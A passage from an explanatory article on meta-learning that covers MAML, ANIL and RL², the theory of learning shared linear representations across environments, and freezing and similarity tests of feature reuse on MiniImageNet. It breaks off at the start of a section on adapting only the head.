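# Meta-learning across environments: whether the shared part learns transferable features

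## How the two loops divide what is learned

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, trains a system on many separate learning problems so that it picks up a new one quickly and from little data. Ordinary training starts from scratch on one problem, so a network that learns to tell cats from dogs still cannot tell cats from horses. A meta-learning system trains on cats against dogs, then on foxes against wolves, then on thousands of other pairs. Its designers then give it a few labelled pictures of each of two animals that were absent from training and measure how well it separates them.

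*Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) traces meta-learning to 1987, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed networks that receive their own weights as input and predict updates to them. Sebastian Thrun later defined a system as learning to learn if its performance on problems from some family improves with the number of those problems it has met. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) recounts that the field revived with the rise of deep learning, once larger datasets and more computing power were available.

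Each environment is a separate learning problem with its own data, rules or rewards. Papers on learning from few examples usually call it a task. The inner loop learns within one environment by changing the environment-specific part, which lasts only as long as that environment does. The outer loop learns more slowly, across environments. It changes the shared part, the parameters or rules the learner starts with in each new environment, so that the inner loop works better in later environments.

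This division does not make clear what the shared part learns. It might learn features that work in new environments, where a feature is a quantity the network computes from its input, such as a signal for pointed ears. Or it might learn little more than facts about the training environments, such as which animals appeared and which label each one had. Both kinds of shared part can score very well during training, but only the first helps with animals that were not in the training data.

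### Environments, support sets and query sets

A meta-learning experiment draws its training and test environments from an environment distribution. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot cook, for which each kitchen is an environment with its own layout and appliances. Ideally the outer loop would learn how to use a stove, which carries over from one kitchen to the next, and the inner loop would learn where each kitchen keeps its cutlery.

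The data from each environment are split into a support set, on which the system adapts, and a query set, on which the researcher scores the result. A common format in image classification is "five-way one-shot", in which the environment has five classes and the support set has one labelled picture of each. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards, the support set is the agent's own experience in the environment. A badly chosen first action therefore reduces both the reward and the information the agent gets, so the shared part has to include some way of exploring.

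In each cycle of meta-training, the system adapts on a training environment's support set and makes predictions on its query set, and the outer loop adjusts the shared part to reduce the query error. In meta-testing, the researcher fixes the shared part and runs the inner loop on the support set of a held-out environment, which the outer loop never used. The system's performance on that environment's query set is the score.

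For the outer loop, a whole environment thus plays the role that a single example plays in ordinary training, so a million observations from ten environments are closer to ten examples than to a million. Hospedales and colleagues call it meta-overfitting when the shared part works on the training environments but fails on new ones, and they note that this is relatively common when training environments are few. In their account, the shared part then restricts the inner loop too tightly to solutions that suit the training environments.

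The general objective has two levels. Write ω for the shared part, θ for the environment-specific part, Sᵢ and Qᵢ for the support and query sets of environment i, and Lᵢ for its loss, a number that measures error. Then:

Outer loop: choose ω to minimize Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ(ω); Qᵢ)

Inner loop: θᵢ(ω) is the θ that minimizes Lᵢ(θ, ω; Sᵢ)

The second line of the formula is nested inside the first. For every candidate ω, the inner loop produces one adapted θᵢ per environment, and the outer loop compares candidates by the query losses of these θᵢ. The inner loop takes ω as given and cannot change it. In real systems, the inner loop rarely reaches the minimum that the formula specifies. It usually stops after a few steps, and some systems do no explicit minimization at all.

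These two lines contain no term for features. Any ω that gives low query losses after adaptation satisfies the objective, whether the low losses come from general features or from stored answers.

### MAML, a learned starting point

The most influential instance of the objective is MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced. Its shared part is a starting point: one complete set of network weights θ from which learning in every environment begins. Its inner loop is ordinary gradient descent, which nudges the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. With one step of size α,

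θ′ᵢ = θ − α ∇Lᵢ(θ; Sᵢ)

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the weights. The outer loop then moves the starting point, with its own step size β, so as to reduce the query losses of the adapted weights:

θ ← θ − β ∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ; Qᵢ)

The second equation evaluates the loss at θ′ᵢ but takes the gradient with respect to θ, so by the chain rule environment i contributes (I − αHᵢ) ∇Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ; Qᵢ), where I is the identity matrix and Hᵢ is the matrix of second derivatives of the support loss. The factor in brackets accounts for how θ′ᵢ changes when θ changes slightly. Including it requires an extra backward pass through the network, which a variant called first-order MAML avoids by dropping the factor.

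Finn and colleagues described the effect of this procedure in two ways. In the first, the outer loop builds an internal representation that suits many environments, so slight fine-tuning, mainly of the top layer, is enough. In the second, it finds weights to which the losses on new environments are highly sensitive, so small changes to the weights bring large improvements. Both descriptions fit the equations, but they imply different things about the shared part.

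A network can be divided into a body, which is every layer except the last, and a head, the last layer, which turns features into outputs. Under feature reuse, the inner loop solves a new environment by changing little beyond the head, so the shared part must already contain features that suit that environment. Under representation change, the inner loop alters the features themselves, so the shared part only needs to be a starting point from which the inner loop can learn suitable features.

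### Three forms of shared part

An outer loop can learn things other than an initialization. *Rethinking Meta-Learning from a Learning Lens* (2024) argues that "learning a good initialization" is an incomplete account even of methods like MAML, and proposes treating the shared part as a function that maps an environment to a model for it. On that view, MAML is one way to implement the function, using gradient descent to produce the model.

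In other systems, a network adapts through its memory or context. RL², which two groups proposed independently in 2016, is a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from each step to the next. At every step it reads the current situation, its previous action and the reward that followed, and updates the hidden state. The hidden state carries over between episodes in the same environment and resets in a new one. The weights are the shared part, and the hidden state is the environment-specific part. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the weights to maximize total reward over all episodes in an environment. Transformers and other networks that read a sequence of examples as input can adapt in the same way. Adapting to data in the input without changing the weights is usually called in-context learning.

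Hospedales and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a small example. A function g with parameters ω reads a support set and returns the coefficients of a linear regression. The outer loop chooses ω to minimize the squared error of those coefficients on query data. Learning a new environment then takes one evaluation of g, because the outer loop has already done the optimization.

In the third form, the outer loop learns the rule for updating the weights. The weights can start from scratch in each environment, as in work on learning a reinforcement learning rule from many games.

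It is unclear which form transfers best. Beck and colleagues reason that MAML has an advantage outside the environment distribution because its inner loop is a general learning algorithm that can, under specific conditions, learn any environment from its starting point. A recurrent network trained end to end on a narrow range of environments has no such fallback. But the results that Hoppmann and Scholz collect do not consistently show this advantage. In a test outside the training distribution, where a simulated running robot had to match a target speed, RL² reached a reward of about −150 almost from the beginning, and MAML did no better than −400. Hoppmann and Scholz could not determine the reason from the published results. The generality of gradient descent may help only after many steps, and tests of fast adaptation allow few.

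### Two environments and one parameter

A small example shows how the inner loop changes what the outer loop learns. A model with one parameter θ is trained on two environments. Environment A has the loss ½·1·(θ − 0)², which is lowest at θ = 0. Environment B has the loss ½·3·(θ − 10)², which is lowest at θ = 10. The factors 1 and 3 are the curvatures, so at the same distance from the optimum, B's loss is three times as steep as A's.

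Joint training, the plain alternative to meta-learning, finds the θ that minimizes the sum of the two losses without adaptation. That θ is the curvature-weighted average of the two optima, (1·0 + 3·10)/4 = 7.5.

Now allow one inner step of size 0.25 before scoring. For a quadratic loss with curvature a, the gradient is a times the distance to the optimum, so a step of size α multiplies that distance by (1 − αa). In A the distance shrinks to 75 per cent of what it was, and in B to 25 per cent. The loss after the step is still quadratic in the starting point, but its curvature is now a(1 − αa)², which gives 1 × 0.75² = 0.5625 for A and 3 × 0.25² = 0.1875 for B. These are MAML's weights, and its starting point is

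(0.5625·0 + 0.1875·10)/(0.5625 + 0.1875) = 2.5.

MAML therefore starts much nearer to A, where the inner step removes less of the error. In B, one step removes three quarters of any error. First-order MAML, which drops one factor of (1 − αa) from the gradient, weights each environment by a(1 − αa). This weight is 0.75 for both, so first-order MAML settles at 5. The losses are as follows.

| Method | Starting point | Loss before the step (A, B) | Loss after the step (A, B) | Sum after the step |
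|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 7.5 | 28.1, 9.4 | 15.8, 0.6 | 16.4 |
| First-order MAML | 5 | 12.5, 37.5 | 7.0, 2.3 | 9.4 |
| MAML | 2.5 | 3.1, 84.4 | 1.8, 5.3 | 7.0 |

Before adaptation, MAML's starting point is by far the worst, with a total loss of 87.5 against 37.5 for joint training, but after one step it is the best. The distance between the MAML and joint-training solutions depends on the step size. With a step size of zero, MAML is the same as joint training and starts at 7.5. At about 0.17, it starts at 5, halfway between the optima of A and B. At one third, a single step solves B from anywhere, so MAML starts exactly at A's optimum.

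*On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2019) derives the same weighting for any number of quadratic environments with many parameters, using matrices in place of the two curvatures. When all the curvatures are equal, the weights are equal too, and *Online Meta-Learning* (2019) shows that MAML and joint training then arrive at the same point. If A and B both had curvature 1, both methods would start at 5. *When Does Adaptation Win?* (2026), a study of quantum control, uses this result to treat MAML's starting point as the solution for the average environment, for any inner step size in the stable range. The equality is exact for a single inner step and approximate for several small ones.

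*How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?* (Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2020) analyses when MAML does much better than joint training. It calls an environment hard if gradient descent converges slowly on it, so A is the hard one here. In a linear model with many hard and easy environments, MAML gains a lot only if the optima of the hard environments are close to one another and far from the centre of the easy ones. If R measures the distance between the hard and easy centres and r the spread of the hard optima, joint training has roughly 1 + R²/r times the excess error of MAML. The gain disappears when the hard environments are extremely hard, because an environment with almost no curvature has almost no loss anywhere and so has little effect on either solution.

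The formula also covers small support sets, where the inner step follows a noisy estimate of the gradient. With d inputs and m support examples, an environment's weight becomes a(1 − αa)² + ((d + 1)/m)·α²a³. For a one-input regression with the curvatures of A and B, five support examples move MAML's starting point from 2.5 to about 5.9, and a single example moves it to about 8.4, beyond the joint solution. The inner step no longer reliably corrects the error on B, so it is better to start close to B. The shared part that the outer loop learns therefore depends on how much data the inner loop will have, even when the environments stay the same.

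Collins and colleagues looked for the same pattern in neural networks on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. They defined hard environments as five characters from one alphabet, which tend to look alike, and easy ones as characters from five alphabets. With one hard alphabet in training and another in testing, MAML classified 95.4 per cent of characters correctly in hard held-out environments. With five of each, it classified 81.2 per cent correctly. Joint training scored between 45 and 49 per cent in both settings. This fits the theory, though Collins and colleagues did not measure whether the hard optima lay close together but inferred it from the number of alphabets.

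The model in the example with A and B has one parameter and so no features to learn, yet MAML still beats joint training by more than two to one after adaptation. Collins and colleagues also conclude that MAML can gain by its choice of starting point without necessarily learning a representation. A good score after adaptation is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned transferable features.

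MAML's advantage can also disappear when data is scarce. MAML usually uses half of each environment's data for the inner step and half for scoring it. Its objective is also flatter. In the example, its weights sum to 0.75, against 4 for joint training, so the same sampling noise moves the minimum further. *Modeling and Optimization Trade-off in Meta-learning* (Gao and Sener, 2020) proves bounds for linear regression in which the estimation error of both methods falls at the same rate as environments and examples accumulate, with larger constants for MAML when the inner step is small enough. In the paper's simulations, MAML almost certainly had the lower loss after adaptation when environments and examples were both plentiful. When both were scarce, joint training could have the lower loss more than half the time, because MAML's shared part, though better in theory, was harder to estimate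 from a few environments.

### Four tests of what the shared part contains

Scores after adaptation are weak evidence about features, so researchers have devised more direct tests. Four are common, and each leaves something unmeasured.

The simplest test is to freeze some of the layers after meta-training, so that the inner loop can't change them, and measure accuracy in held-out environments. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu et al., 2019) applied this to image classifiers trained with MAML, freezing the lowest layer, then the lowest two, and so on until only the head could change. The head has to stay free because the meaning of each output changes between environments. The five outputs may stand for dog, cat, frog, cupcake and phone in one environment and for airplane, frog, boat, car and pumpkin in the next, and the model can learn only from the support set that frog has moved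 from the third output to the second. If accuracy holds with every layer below the head frozen, the shared features were sufficient.

The frozen features were sufficient for those held-out environments, but a frozen body will do well when test classes closely resemble training classes, even if its features would fail on less familiar ones. Freezing the body at test time also does not show whether the outer loop would have found the same features if the body had never adapted during training. The test does not apply directly to a recurrent network or a transformer, whose weights already stay fixed during adaptation, so the experimenter has to intervene on the memory or the context instead.

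A second approach is to record a layer's activations on the same inputs before and after the inner loop and measure their similarity. Raghu and colleagues used two measures, canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA). CCA finds combinations of units in the two recordings that vary together. CKA measures whether inputs that lie close together in one recording also lie close together in the other. Both scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 means the recordings are identical except for transformations the measure ignores. A score near 1 throughout the body suggests feature reuse.

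Similarity scores measure how much the inner loop changes the body's features, not whether those features are useful. A body of useless features would also score 1 if the inner loop left it unchanged. The scores can also miss important changes, because CCA ignores any invertible linear remixing of a layer's units. An inner loop could amplify one faint feature enough to alter what the head can learn in a few steps, and the CCA score would stay the same. Similarity scores are most informative alongside a freezing test, which shows whether the change affected accuracy.

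Neither method detects memorization, in which the shared part solves the training environments by itself and the system never learns to use data from a new one. *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* (2020) describes how this happens in MAML when the initialization already solves every training environment, so the inner step isn't needed. Memorization is possible when one fixed function can solve all the training environments. Otherwise, the environments are mutually exclusive and the system has to adapt. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2019) points out that most meta-learning algorithms assume mutual exclusivity without stating it. Predicting the pose of objects from a small set of training objects violates this assumption.

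To detect memorization, the experimenter scores the system before adaptation, or adapts it on the support set of the wrong environment. If the query score in a training environment is as good without the right support data as with it, the support data did not help. A good score before adaptation does not always indicate memorization, because some families of environments have one solution that also covers new members. A poor score before adaptation also proves little. In the example above, MAML's starting point had a total loss of 87.5 before the step, and a classifier whose labels change places between environments will score at chance before adaptation however good its features are. Swapping support sets can also mislead, because a system may use its support data only to recognize which training environment it is in and then recall a stored answer. The wrong data will ruin its score, which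 can be mistaken for evidence of real learning, but the system will still fail on an environment it has no answer for.

Scoring on held-out environments tests transfer directly. Hoppmann and Scholz first calculate a gap for each environment, the loss on the query data minus the loss on the data used for adaptation, which measures how well learning in that environment generalizes. They then sum the gaps over the held-out environments and subtract the sum over the training environments. A large result indicates meta-overfitting. The result should be read alongside the raw scores, since a system that learns equally badly everywhere also gets a result near zero. Comparing losses across environments also requires a common scale, which reinforcement learning often lacks because each environment may define reward differently.

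Held-out scores do not show why a system succeeded or failed. A low score may come from poor features, or from good features and an inner loop with too little data to use them. The meaning of a score also depends on how much the held-out environments differ from the training ones. Hoppmann and Scholz separate held-out environments from the same distribution from those outside it. In their example of the first kind, a simulated racing car trains on tracks of varying slipperiness and is then tested at a level of slipperiness it has never driven on. The test track is held out, but it differs from the training tracks in only one number. Adding a thousand more such tracks would increase the number of environments but hardly change their diversity.

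## Linear problems that share a few directions

Nobody knows in advance what the shared part of a deep network ought to contain. There is one family of problems in which researchers do know, because they define the shared part themselves. In environment i, the target for an input x is

y = xᵀB wᵢ + noise.

The input x is a list of d numbers. B is a table with d rows and k columns, where k is much smaller than d, and it is the same in every environment. The list wᵢ has k numbers and is specific to environment i. For example, if x holds a hundred measurements of a house, B could combine them into five quantities, such as size and state of repair, and wᵢ would hold the price of each quantity in city i.

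The five quantities Bᵀx are the features. In the correct split, the outer loop learns B and the inner loop learns wᵢ. A learner that already has B needs to estimate five numbers in a new city instead of a hundred.

The data determine B only up to multiplication by an invertible k-by-k matrix, because multiplying B by such a matrix and every wᵢ by its inverse leaves all the targets unchanged. Recovering B therefore means recovering the k-dimensional subspace that its columns span. The usual measure of error is the sine of the largest angle between the learned subspace and the true one. It is 0 when the two coincide and 1 when the learned subspace contains a direction perpendicular to the true one.

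### How the error falls with more environments

Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, analysed a learner with two stages. In the first, it chooses B and a separate head for each training environment so as to minimize the squared error over all of them. In the second, it freezes B and fits a new head to the new environment by least squares. Its excess error, meaning the error beyond that of the true B and w, scales as

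dk/(n₁T) + k/n₂.

Here T is the number of training environments, n₁ the number of examples in each, and n₂ the number of examples from the new environment. Learning from the new environment alone gives d/n₂. All three fractions multiply the noise variance, and the formula omits constants and logarithmic factors.

Each term divides a number of unknowns by the number of examples available to estimate them. B has dk entries, and the training environments supply n₁T examples in total. The new head has k entries and n₂ examples. The table shows the results for d = 100, k = 5, n₁ = 50 and n₂ = 25.

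| Training environments | Error from B | Error from the new head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| None (learning alone) | | | 4.0 |

Beyond 50 environments, most of the error comes from the new environment's own 25 examples, and more training environments cannot reduce that part.

These numbers illustrate the formula but lie outside the conditions of the theorem, which requires n₁ to be well above d. With that many examples, a learner could solve each training environment on its own. *Sample Efficient Linear Meta-Learning by Alternating Minimization* (Thekumparampil, Jain and colleagues, 2021) removed this requirement. When the noise is low, its method needs about k² + k log T examples per environment, which is 48 for k = 5 and T = 100. The first term of the error grows by a factor of k,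 so a hundred environments give 0.5 + 0.2 instead of 0.1 + 0.2, which is still far below 4.

Pooling also helps with fewer environments than early theory suggested. Older bounds required about dk² examples in total for pooling, while learning M environments separately takes Md, so pooling was guaranteed to help only with at least k² environments. *Learning with Shared Representations* (2024) lowers the pooled total to the larger of dk and √(Mdk²) when the environments use all the directions about equally. For ten environments with d = 100 and k = 5, pooling then takes 500 examples and learning separately takes 1,000.

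The first term of the formula shrinks with n₁ as well as with T, which is surprising because an outer loop normally treats a whole environment as a single example. A 2016 analysis by Andreas Maurer and others, which Du and colleagues discuss, assumed only that all environments come from one distribution. Its error bound falls with T but not with more data from each environment, and in some cases no learner can do better. Du and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that the training environments together cover whatever the new one needs.

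### What the training environments must cover

Three training environments are too few to learn all of B, because three lists wᵢ can span at most three directions and B has five. The training data would contain nothing about the other two. The formula doesn't account for this, and gives an error of 3.3 + 0.2 for three environments, against 4 for learning alone. *Sample Efficient Subspace-based Representations for Nonlinear Meta-Learning* (2021) states that models of this kind need at least as many environments as features. Du and colleagues require twice as many, and also that the wᵢ spread roughly evenly over all k directions.

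Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, state the condition in a form that also covers nonlinear features. Let φ be the true features and φ′ any candidate for them. For each training environment, fit the best head on top of φ′ and record how much more loss remains than with φ. Call the average of these losses D_train(φ′). Then do the same for every head that a new environment might have, and call the worst result D_new(φ′). The training environments are (ν, ε)-diverse if, for every candidate φ′,

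D_new(φ′) ≤ D_train(φ′)/ν + ε.

If ν is close to 1 and ε is zero, features that work in training work almost as well in any new environment. If ν is 0.01, the loss in a new environment could be 0.1 even when the training loss is 0.001. In the linear model, ν is, up to a constant, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of wᵢwᵢᵀ over the training environments. That eigenvalue is the average squared weight that the environments place on the direction they use least.

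The condition fails in a simple case. Let k = 2, with columns b₁ and b₂, and let every training environment have wᵢ = (aᵢ, 0) for some number aᵢ. The average of wᵢwᵢᵀ then has a smallest eigenvalue of zero. Every target is aᵢ·xᵀb₁ plus noise, so the data don't depend on b₂, and no learning algorithm can recover it from any number of these environments.

Suppose a new environment has w = (0, 1), so its target depends only on b₂. The learned second column is arbitrary. If d = 100 and that column is a random direction perpendicular to b₁, it captures on average about 1 per cent of the variation in the target. However many examples the inner loop uses to fit its head, it will still miss the other 99 per cent. The system would score perfectly on held-out environments from the training distribution, because they also use only b₁, so testing on them would not reveal the problem.

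A direction that appears rarely is harder to learn than the number of environments suggests. Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe (2026), in *The Geometry of Multitask Learning*, give the example of T − 1 environments along one direction and a single environment along a second. They prove that, for linear regression, the distance between the learned and true subspaces scales as

√(d/(λn₁T)) + √(d/(λ²n₁²T)),

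where λ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the average of wᵢwᵢᵀ. No method can do better by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same λ.

In the lopsided example λ is 1/T. The first term becomes √(d/n₁), which does not depend on T, and the second becomes √(dT)/n₁, which grows with T. With d = 100 and n₁ = 1,000, the distance is about 0.42 for a hundred environments and 0.63 for a thousand. If the environments divide evenly between the two directions, the distance is 0.05 for a hundred and 0.015 for a thousand. Each extra environment along the common direction adds estimation noise in all hundred input directions, and the signal from the one environment along the other direction has to be detected against the total noise.

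This distance matters for new environments because Cai and colleagues also bound the error there by a constant times k/n₂ plus the squared distance. More data from the new environment reduces the first term but not the second. The result still improves on earlier bounds, which in the lopsided example contained a term √(dT/n₁) and so guaranteed nothing at these sizes.

### Why adapting the head recovers B

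Du and colleagues assume that the first stage finds the best B and heads, but they do not say how. This is a substantial assumption because B and the heads multiply each other, so the loss is not convex and gradient descent might in principle settle on a poor solution.

Several methods avoid this by exploiting the linear model. *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (2020) averages the matrix y²xxᵀ over all examples and keeps its top k directions. Inputs that extend far along the true subspace tend to produce large outputs, so weighting by y² makes the average larger in those directions. Thekumparampil and colleagues point out that this estimate remains inexact even when the targets contain no noise. Their method alternates between fitting the heads with B fixed and fitting B with the heads fixed, and it needs a reasonably accurate starting point.

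Ding, Du and Fang (2026), in *Near-optimal and Efficient First-Order Algorithm for Multi-Task Learning...*, run plain gradient descent on B and the heads from a random start, then add a second phase with a penalty that keeps the two at a similar scale. The average error over the training environments reaches dk/(n₁T), the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. However, the guarantee requires about dk examples per environment, or 500 when d = 100 and k = 5. With that much data, learning each environment separately would already reduce the error to about 0.2.

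MAML uses no such knowledge of the problem, but Collins, Mokhtari and colleagues (2022) proved in *MAML and ANIL Provably Learn Representations* that it can still recover the true subspace. Their proof also covers ANIL (Almost No Inner Loop), a variant from Raghu and colleagues in which the inner loop changes only the head.

The mechanism is easiest to follow in first-order ANIL with unlimited data and with inputs that are uncorrelated and have unit variance. Write F for the learned table of features, v for the starting head and vᵢ for the head after adaptation to environment i. One inner step of size α gives

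vᵢ = (I − αFᵀF)v + αFᵀB wᵢ.

The first part is the same in every environment. The second part depends on wᵢ, so different environments get different heads. If v starts at zero and the columns of F start at the right scale, the first part is initially zero, and the proof shows that it stays small.

The outer loop then updates F with a step of size β, using the gradient at the adapted heads. Over n environments the update is

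F ← F(I − β·average(vᵢvᵢᵀ)) + βB·average(wᵢvᵢᵀ).

The second term is B times a matrix, so it lies entirely inside the true subspace. Any part of F outside that subspace can therefore come only from the old F, and the factor in brackets shrinks it at every step by an amount that depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the average of vᵢvᵢᵀ. If the adapted heads span all k directions, the unwanted part shrinks in all of them, and the distance to the true subspace falls exponentially. If the heads all lie along one line, the eigenvalue is zero and the other directions never improve, so training also depends on the diversity condition.

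Without an inner loop, every environment uses the same head v, and the update becomes

F ← F(I − βvvᵀ) + βB·average(wᵢ)vᵀ.

The matrix vvᵀ has only one nonzero eigenvalue, so each step can improve F in one direction at most. For example, with k = 2, β = 0.2 and two environments whose adapted heads stay at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average of vᵢvᵢᵀ is half the identity matrix. Each step then multiplies the unwanted part of F by 0.9, and about 0.5 per cent of it remains after 50 steps. A single shared head fixed at (½, ½) also multiplies the error in the combination (1, 1) by 0.9 per step, but it leaves the error in (1, −1) unchanged. In real training v could rotate and reach the other directions in turn, but in the simulations of Collins and colleagues it kept roughly the same direction throughout, and joint training did not recover the subspace.

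Joint training is weak here because it uses a single head for all environments. The learner that Du and colleagues analysed has no MAML-style inner loop, but it recovers B too, because it keeps a separate head for each training environment. MAML and ANIL get separate heads by adapting one starting head.

MAML's inner loop also changes F, and this hinders learning. In the first-order version, the extra change weakens the factor that shrinks the unwanted part of F. The proof for ANIL covers any starting distance below about 0.95, but the proof for MAML requires a starting distance of the order of k^(−0.75)·κ^(−1.5), where κ measures how unevenly the true heads spread over the k directions and equals 1 when they spread evenly. Leaving out constants, k = 5 gives 0.30 when κ = 1 and 0.06 when κ = 3. The proof for first-order MAML also requires the true heads to average close to zero.

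The conditions in the proof for MAML also mattered in simulation. Collins and colleagues used problems with d = 20 and k = 3 in which the true heads clustered around (10, 10, 10), so most of their weight lay along one direction. MAML converged at the exponential rate when it started at a distance between 0.65 and 0.7, but not from a random start, at a distance of about 0.99. First-order MAML failed from both. When the heads instead centred on zero, all the methods recovered the subspace.

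With limited data, the guarantees depend heavily on k. For d = 100, k = 5 and 100 environments per outer step, the bound for first-order ANIL is about 25 support examples and 6 query examples per environment, leaving out constants. The bound for exact ANIL is 250 support examples, more than the 100 a learner would need without sharing. Its bound is larger because second-order updates multiply more noisy quantities together. Exact ANIL therefore has a useful guarantee only when k is far smaller than d.

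These proofs also assume that F has exactly k columns, although k is unknown in practice. They need an initialization slightly aligned with the true subspace, which a random one in many dimensions is not. Yüksel, Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *First-order ANIL provably learns representations despite overparametrization*, dropped both assumptions. They gave F more columns than necessary and studied the limit of infinitely many environments with few examples each. First-order ANIL still converged to the true subspace, and F's components in the unneeded directions shrank to zero.

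The extra features fade because support data is scarce. Features outside the true subspace carry no signal, but with a small support set they add random error to the adapted head. This raises the query loss, so the outer loop shrinks them. With unlimited support data they don't raise the loss, and the outer loop leaves them in place. The support and query sets must be separate for this to work, because a learner evaluated on its own support data overfits and keeps the extra directions. Yüksel and colleagues proved their result for true heads that spread evenly over the k directions, and they conjecture that it holds for uneven ones.

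### Assumptions that deep networks break

The theory extends only in part to the nonlinear features that deep networks compute. Du and colleagues prove a similar rate for general features, replacing dk with a measure of the feature class's complexity, and another for networks with one hidden layer. Tripuraneni and colleagues do the same for deeper networks. All these results assume that training finds the best solution and that inputs have the same distribution in every environment. They show how much data would suffice to learn the shared features, but not that MAML would find them. Yüksel and colleagues observe that, outside linear models, most theory covers only the fine-tuning on a new environment.

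Inputs often differ between environments, and the linear result allows this within limits. Du and colleagues require the training inputs to vary in every direction that the new environment's inputs do, and the first term of the error grows as this coverage gets worse. If the new inputs have ten times the variance of the training inputs along some direction, the error from B with a hundred environments rises from 0.1 to 1. The mismatch could be much larger for a classifier trained on photographs and tested on sketches.

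The first stage also has all the training environments available at once. *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (2025) treats environments that arrive one after another. To reach an error of ε, its algorithm needs on the order of (kT + dk³)/ε² examples. Learning every environment separately would take about dT/ε². For d = 100 and k = 5, the two counts are equal at roughly 130 environments, so with only 50 environments the algorithm is not guaranteed to need fewer examples.

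The division between the loops depends most on the assumption that all environments share B exactly. Cai and colleagues list this assumption among the limits of their analysis, along with a known k, equal amounts of data in every environment and independence between environments. If a new target contains an extra term xᵀu, where u lies outside the subspace, a learner that adapts only its head has no feature for that term and cannot fit it, however many examples it gets. The inner loop would have to change F itself, the step that made MAML harder to analyse than ANIL and more sensitive to its starting point.

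## Image classification with features that barely change

MAML's inner loop can change every layer of a deep network, so in principle it could build features that the shared part lacks. Because the true features aren't known, researchers have to test whether it does by intervening on trained networks. In the best-known experiments of this kind, Raghu and colleagues asked whether MAML succeeds by reusing features or by rapidly changing its representations.

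The experiments used the network from the original MAML paper, which is tiny by current standards. Its body has four convolutional layers with 32 filters each, for a total of about 29,000 weights. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides over the image and responds to one local pattern. The head is a single linear layer with five outputs and about 4,000 weights.

The images came from MiniImageNet, which has 100 classes from the large ImageNet photograph collection, with 600 colour images per class at 84 by 84 pixels. The usual split, described in *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2022), uses 64 classes for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing. Each environment has five classes, with one or five labelled images of each, so random guessing is right 20 per cent of the time. The 64 training classes yield about 7.6 million sets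 of five, but all of these environments draw on the same 38,400 photographs.

### Freezing the body

Raghu and colleagues trained MAML normally, with five inner steps per environment. At test time they ran ten inner steps but froze some of the layers. The table gives the percentage of query images that the network classified correctly, averaged over three training runs.

| Frozen layers | One example per class | Five examples per class |
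|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 63.1 |
| First | 46.5 | 63.0 |
| First two | 46.4 | 62.6 |
| First three | 46.3 | 61.2 |
| All four | 46.3 | 61.0 |

With one example per class, freezing the whole body lowers accuracy by 0.6 points, not much more than the variation between runs. With five examples it lowers accuracy by 2.1 points, a small but real loss, and most of it appears when the third layer freezes. The same network with random features reaches 43.1 per cent with five examples when only its head adapts. Training therefore adds about 20 points, and adapting the body at test time accounts for about two of them. The pattern was already present after 10,000 of the 30,000 training iterations.

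The frozen features suffice for classes that the outer loop never used, so the shared part has learned more than how to tell the training classes apart. But the held-out classes also consist of ImageNet photographs of the same size, so features that suffice for them are not necessarily general. Later work disputes whether the result would hold on a benchmark that requires more adaptation in the inner loop.

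### Measuring how much the features change

Freezing shows that the body does not need to change, but the inner loop could still be changing it substantially. Raghu and colleagues therefore also compared each layer's activations before and after adaptation. Their CCA score averages the correlations between matching combinations of filters, and their CKA score measures how much the layer still treats the same pairs of images as similar.

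The CCA score between features before and after adaptation was above 0.9 for every layer of the body and below 0.5 for the head, and CKA scores followed the same pattern. Two MAML networks trained from different random weights have an average CCA score of only 0.51 across the body, so adaptation changes the features far less than retraining would. The third and fourth layers scored slightly lower than the first two, probably because small differences in the lower layers accumulate.

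A layer's features can change in important ways while its CKA score stays high. *Does MAML Only Work via Feature Re-use?* (2021) avoids the measure because Ding and others had found that CKA did not detect a change until they removed up to 97 per cent of a layer's principal components, the independent directions in which its activations vary. Suppose, for example, that a layer computes two uncorrelated features with variances 9 and 1. Deleting the second leaves CKA at 0.99, because the large feature dominates the similarities between inputs. The score would be just as high if a new environment depended on the small feature. CCA does not weight features by size in this way, and the freezing test measures accuracy directly, so Raghu and colleagues' conclusion doesn't rest on CKA alone.

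CKA can still detect large changes in these networks. *Contextual Gradient Scaling for Few-Shot Learning* (2021) repeated the test on MiniImageNet with five examples per class. MAML again scored near 1 in every part of the body, while two methods whose inner loops alter the upper layers scored much lower there.

The head's score is low partly because the format changes what the outputs mean between environments. A head that never changed would average 20 per cent accuracy even if the body separated the five classes perfectly.

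### Adapting only the head

If the body does not need to adapt at test time, it may not need to adapt during training either. Raghu and colleagues tested this with ANIL, which removes the body's inner-loop updates in both phases but still trains every layer in the outer loop.

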